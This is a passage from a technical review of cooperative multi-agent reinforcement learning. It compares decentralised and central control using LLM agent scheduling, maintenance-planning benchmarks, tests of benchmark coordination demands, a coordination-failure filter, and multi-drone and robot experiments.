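Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, train only the choice of which agents communicate and leave the language models unchanged. Three agents with different roles work on a question over several rounds, and a final step combines their answers. In each round, an agent can send information to all or selected partners, request it from all or selected partners, work alone, or switch off. The shared reward is the task score minus a penalty for token use. As in QMIX, the method assigns credit by combining the agents' local values monotonically. The table gives average accuracy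 on nine benchmarks for two underlying models.

| Method | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 57.77% | 56.79% |
| Debate with fixed links | 58.96% | 54.91% |
| Agent Q-Mix, an earlier learned scheduler | 71.83% | 63.24% |
| ACTS, the new scheduler | 75.01% | 69.43% |

ACTS also used about 15% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix. Fixed debate performed little or no better than a single model, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though no single model had the same token budget.

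The benefit depended on whether the agents had something useful to tell each other. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 20.00% to 46.67% on HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several documents. On the first 250 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it rose only from 42.40% to 43.20%, a gain of two questions. The scheduler adapted to this difference, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents choosing to switch off 21.3% of the time on the exam and 4.2% on HotpotQA.

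Li and colleagues classify ACTS as decentralised, but each agent's choice depends on a weighted average of the internal states of all the others, including those it has no link to. The system must collect these states before it can decide who talks to whom. The charge for tokens does not cover them because they are not text.

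## How large the loss is when measured

Measuring the loss from decentralisation requires knowing the central optimum, which nobody can compute for most systems of practical size. Bhustali and colleagues therefore built maintenance problems small enough to compute a near-optimal central solution, and trained nine learning algorithms on them.

### Four components, four agents

Each problem has four components with one agent each, and the system works as long as at least $k$ components work. It is a series system when $k = 4$ and a parallel system, like the plant with two machines, when $k = 1$. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Without repairs, an undamaged component has an 18% to 28% chance of becoming badly damaged at each step, and a badly damaged one has a 13% to 22% chance of failing. At each step, an agent can do nothing, inspect its component or repair it.

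| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a repair | 50 | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| Cost of an inspection | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Chance that a repair works | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Sending out crews adds a cost of 4. The shared cost also includes the probability of system failure multiplied by 750, which is three times the sum of the four repair costs. The discount factor is 0.8, so a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a tenth of its value.

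Agents learn about their components only through inspections, which are sometimes wrong. Each agent acts on its belief about its own component, while the central controller acts on all four beliefs. Bhustali and colleagues computed the central reference with SARSOP, a planning algorithm that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy is likely to reach, and averaged the cost of its plan over 100,000 simulated runs. They trained each learning algorithm with 10 random seeds, tested every run at 11 points during training and kept the best result.

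The next table compares the four systems. The loss is an average over the best runs of seven methods that choose each agent's action separately. The central learners, DDQN and JAC, choose a joint action.

| Components that must work | Central reference | Average price | Average extra cost | Price of the two central learners | Price of a tuned heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.54 | 0.3% | 2.0 | 0.3% and 0.4% | 22.1% |
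| 3 | 303.93 | 2.2% | 6.6 | 2.6% and 2.9% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 138.59 | 5.6% | 7.8 | 2.2% and 3.7% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 50.41 | 10.3% | 5.2 | 0.8% and 1.0% | 39.2% |

Bhustali and colleagues conclude that decentralised learning gets worse as redundancy increases. The percentage loss rises at every step, but the extra cost peaks when two components must work and then falls. Part of the percentage rise comes from the denominator, because the central reference cost is about 15 times lower in the parallel system than in the series system. The percentage loss in the repair problem also depends on the denominator. If agent 2 repairs instead of agent 1, the team spends 2 more than necessary, which is 50% of the optimum of 4. Adding a fixed charge of 96 that no agent could influence would reduce the percentage loss from the same mistake to 2%.

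When three components must work, the central learners did slightly worse than the average of the other methods. The 2.2% loss in that setting is not evidence of a loss from decentralisation, because the central learners lost as much even with all the information and full control over the joint action. They did clearly better than the other methods only when there was more redundancy.

### Where the 10.3% comes from

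The parallel system has the largest percentage gap. The last column of the table gives the price for the median of the 10 runs.

| Method | Beliefs each agent uses | Cost of best run | Price, best run | Price, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reference | All four | 50.41 | 0% | |
| DDQN, joint action | All four | 50.81 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| JAC, joint action | All four | 50.89 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
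| DCMAC, separate actions | All four | 53.83 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| IACC | Its own | 53.58 | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| MAPPO | Its own | 54.16 | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Independent PPO | Its own | 54.75 | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| QMIX | Its own | 56.71 | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| Independent actor-critic | Its own | 57.90 | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| VDN | Its own | 58.18 | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Tuned heuristic | All four | 70.19 | 39.2% | |

IACC's best team reaches a cost of 53.58 with local policies, so the team optimum is at most 53.58. If the central reference is optimal, the information loss is at most 3.17, or 6.3%. VDN's best team costs 7.77 more than the reference, so at least 4.60 of its excess has another cause. That cause is most likely learning loss, because sums of local values can produce any deterministic joint policy.

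The policy that produced the 53.58 is a fixed repair schedule. Agent 1 repairs its component every five steps from step 7, and agent 2 does the same from step 4. No agent inspects anything, and components 3 and 4, which cost the most to repair, are left to fail. The agents cannot see a clock, but without inspections a belief follows the same path after every repair, so they can use it to time the next one. Because this schedule uses neither inspections nor shared information, adding both can save at most 6.3% of the reference cost.

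DCMAC's 6.8% loss seems to be mainly learning loss. Every agent sees all four beliefs, so there is no information loss, and separate deterministic choices can match the optimum when all agents have the same information. DCMAC's small policy network may also contribute, as it has 1,868 weights compared with JAC's 10,257.

The individual runs support this reading. All 10 DCMAC runs cost between 53.83 and 54.16, and the best one maintains only component 2, whereas the central reference maintains components 1 and 2. Four of the 10 JAC runs also cost about 53.8, and the worst of these four maintains only component 2. A learner that controls the whole joint action can therefore get stuck on the same plan, but DCMAC did so in all 10 runs.

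The published average of 10.3% appears to include DCMAC, since the figures in the table average 10.3% with it and 10.9% without it. Both averages use the best of 10 runs at its best moment, a measure Bhustali and colleagues chose to find out what each algorithm can attain. The average over the same seven methods is 15.9% when median runs are used. Two runs of the independent actor-critic method cost 222, three times as much as the heuristic. A designer with a good simulator can train 10 teams and keep the best, but one who trains a single team should expect a result closer to the median.

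The reference is also somewhat uncertain, because SARSOP reached its 48-hour time limit before its bounds on the optimal cost met. In the parallel system, the approximate lower bound was 43.67. If the central optimum were that low, IACC's loss would be 22.7% instead of 6.3%. In the series system, VDN's best team had a slightly lower cost than the reference (746.64), but the difference was within the sampling error.

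Bhustali and colleagues tuned every algorithm on the system in which three components must work and kept those settings for the other systems. Some of the loss in the parallel system may therefore reflect poor tuning. The trend held under several changes, including a halved failure penalty, no charge for sending out crews, and systems of two or three components. The size of the loss with 50 or 100 components remains unknown.

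Earlier studies of such large systems used heuristics as their only baseline. The heuristic here inspects a fixed number of components at regular intervals, starting with those most likely to have failed, and repairs only after an inspection. It cannot abandon components 3 and 4, which probably explains much of its cost of 70.19. VDN's best team costs 17% less than the heuristic, but this comparison does not show that a central controller could do better still.

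### What popular benchmarks test

For most cooperative multi-agent benchmarks, the best result a central controller could achieve is unknown, so researchers compare methods by their scores. A high score is evidence of coordination under private information only if the task requires such coordination. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) used MAPPO and independent PPO to check whether 37 scenarios from seven benchmark suites require it.

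The test for whether a scenario needs memory compared two trained versions of each team. One had recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, and the other could react only to the latest observation. A scenario passed if the recurrent team scored significantly higher over 10 paired runs and its actions depended on the past in ways the latest observation did not explain.

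To measure coordination, Tessera and colleagues estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They tested whether an agent's observations and history help predict a partner's action beyond what the partner itself has seen, whether agents' simultaneous actions are linked, and whether an agent's past helps predict a partner's later actions. They counted a link if the estimate exceeded the average obtained after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode.

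| Suite | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | Partner's information predicts actions | Actions linked at the same moment | Actions linked over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (simple movement tasks) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-style battles) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (joint control of a simulated body) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
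| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **All** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Memory raised the score in 16 of 37 scenarios (43%). The recurrent policies depended on the past in all 37, so in the other 21 the agents used history without gaining from it.

In a variant of the repair problem, a display shows both agents which of them has the lower repair cost. If the display goes dark one step before they act, a team with memory incurs a cost of 4 and a team without memory incurs 5. If the display stays on, both teams incur 4, so reaching 4 in this case does not show that an algorithm can cope with hidden information, even if its developers describe the task as a Dec-POMDP. Similarly, a new method's lead in one of the 21 other scenarios may come from faster learning or better exploration rather than better use of history.

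Overcooked V1 hides nothing from the agents, so its five scenarios could hardly have passed. Without them, the share that passed rises from 43% to exactly half. A scenario can also fail the test because the algorithms are too weak to use their memory. Tessera and colleagues give this explanation for Hanabi, where recurrent networks brought no significant gain.

The coordination counts come from a weaker test. Even with no real link, an estimate would exceed the shuffled average about half the time, and a scenario passed if any agent under any training set-up exceeded it. The contrast between suites is more informative than the totals. Overcooked V2 added hidden information to the original game, and the share of scenarios where a partner's information predicts actions rose from one in five to nine in eleven.

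### Finding coordination failures in trained teams

A good average score can also hide rare situations in which a trained team does badly. Searching for them by running many episodes is slow, so Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a filter that needs no simulation. It applies to agents trained by Q-learning on a shared reward, each of which estimates how much reward the team will earn. For a possible starting state $s$, the filter takes the value of each agent's best action and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

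$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_{a_i} Q_i(o_i, a_i) - \max_{a_j} Q_j(o_j, a_j) \right|.$$

The tester runs an episode from $s$ only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about a tenth of random starting states pass.

In the repair problem, suppose agent 1 comes from a team where agent 1 did the repairs, and agent 2 from a team where agent 2 did. Agent 1 expects a reward of −4 and agent 2 expects −6. The gap of 2 correctly indicates a problem, because both will repair, at a cost of 10. But if the two agents learned together that agent 2 repairs, both expect −6 and the gap is zero, although the team's cost is 50% higher than if agent 1 did the repairs.

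The filter can also raise a false alarm when agents disagree only because they know different things. In the version with the coin toss, the best local policies have agent 1 repair every time. Agent 1 sees the toss and expects −4 or −6, while agent 2 does not see it and expects −5.

Gross and colleagues tested the filter on four tasks, one of them with five team sizes, and trained each team with separate networks and with one shared network, for a total of 16 combinations. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% of episodes from random starts. They also combined the filter with a genetic algorithm, which searches for bad starting positions by recombining the worst ones found so far. The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed for four of the combinations.

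| Task | Random starts | Random, filtered | Genetic search | Genetic, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Two agents cover two landmarks, separate networks | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Three agents cover three landmarks, shared network | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies, shared network | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

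Filtering random starts significantly raised the failure rate in 10 of the 16 combinations and lowered it in one. Adding the filter to the genetic search raised the rate in only eight. The main benefit is that finding failures takes less simulation. In the first row, filtered genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000.

The filter fails under several conditions:

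- **The start hardly matters.** In the zombie game, the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, and between 63% and 85% of failures never show a gap at any step.
- **The disagreement comes later.** With two agents and separate networks in the landmark task, 22% of failures had a gap at the start, and another 60% developed one during the episode. Checking at every step would catch more of them, but 38% of successful episodes also cross the threshold at some point.
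- **The estimates are still poor.** For partly trained teams with a shared network, the filter sometimes selected fewer failures than random testing did.
- **The agents have no comparable values.** Policy gradient methods such as MAPPO do not learn a separate value for each agent's actions. VDN and QMIX do, but their local values need not predict the team's reward, so a gap between them would mean little.

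Even when the filter finds a low reward, the cause may not be miscoordination. Gross and colleagues use "coordination failure" only for incompatible choices, not for one agent acting badly on its own, but their reward threshold does not distinguish between these or separate either from bad luck. For example, if agent 1 repairs its machine as planned and the repair doesn't work, the plant stays idle at a cost of 34 although both agents followed the best plan. The threshold also marks the lowest 5% of a team's own results, so a team with the best possible policies would have about as many "failures" as a poor one.

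Gross and colleagues counted visible mishaps to see how far they overlap with failures. In the landmark task, two agents with separate networks collided in 48% of failures and 22% of other episodes, so about half of the failures involved no collision.

In the speaker and listener task, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in 99% of failures, but also in 64% of the other episodes, which makes about 66% overall. The standard task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would be wrong about two thirds of the time. These teams had apparently learned little or no communication, and the filter's best result in the table comes from them. The filter may have picked out starting positions where a wrong guess is penalised especially heavily, rather than rare breakdowns in otherwise good teamwork.

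### Robots with local policies

The optimum is rarely known for physical systems, but some experiments compare local policies with a strong central controller on the same hardware. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025), three drones carry one load on cables and bring it to a given position and angle. Each drone observes its own motion, its ID number, and the position and angle of the load and the target, but receives nothing from the other drones. The team trained the policies with MAPPO in simulation for 17 hours and used them on the real drones without further training.

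The central controller repeatedly computes the best motion for the whole system from a physical model. In a test where the load had to move 2 metres and turn, the results were:

| Measure | Local policies | Central controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 0.52 m | 0.45 m | +16% |
| Average angle error | 22.9° | 16.2° | +41% |
| Time to reach the target | 8.36 s | 6.84 s | +22% |
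| Final position error | 0.04 m | 0.05 m | −20% |
| Computing time per decision | 6 ms | 78 ms | −92% |

Zeng and colleagues note that comparing average errors favours the central controller, because it follows a planned path while the local policies are given only the end point. The differences do not measure the loss from decentralisation alone, since the two controllers also use different methods and neither is known to be optimal. They do show that local policies can come fairly close to the central controller's performance on a task where every agent's action immediately affects the others. The load helps, because all the drones see it move when one of them pulls.

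The central controller's computing time grows to 267 ms with six drones, while that of a local policy stays the same. Local policies also coped better when one drone stopped cooperating. When Zeng and colleagues took over one drone and steered it away, the other two corrected the load's position. A policy trained to use the states of all drones failed the same test.

The loss from local control can also be far larger. In *persistent monitoring*, agents keep revisiting a set of places so that none goes unobserved for long. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) compares a decentralised method with a central version whose agents share one map and one estimate of the state. In simulation, the central version cut the average longest gap between visits by 72.6%. In the terms used for the price of decentralisation, the decentralised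 gap was 265% longer than the central one. The decentralised agents concentrated on their own surroundings and neglected the rest of the network.

Two robot teams with the same information can also perform differently. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Llanes, Jensen and Coogan, 2026) describes a drone landing on a moving rover. Each robot had its own policy and could see the other's position and speed. With plain neural networks, 60% of landings on the real hardware succeeded. When the networks instead set goals for a short-range planner that used a physical model of the robot, all the landings succeeded. The observations were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the form of the policies and how well they carried over from simulation.

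In some experiments, decentralised policies did better than central ones. In *CHORUS*, Doshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained robots to imitate human operators. The robots shared one network, which took as input a robot's own camera images and a prompt naming that robot. In tests on real hardware, robots acting on their own views did better than a central policy that received all the views, though each task had only 10 to 18 trials. In *MUSIC* (2026), separate policies for two simulated hands at a keyboard learned faster and achieved better final results than one policy for both, although all the policies received the same observations.

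In both results, the learned central policies fell short of the central optimum, so the comparison doesn't show that local policies beat that optimum, and a loss calculated from it would be too low. Doshi and colleagues also deliberately kept the information loss small. They demonstrated each task in ways that kept the partner and the workspace in view of at least one of each robot's cameras.
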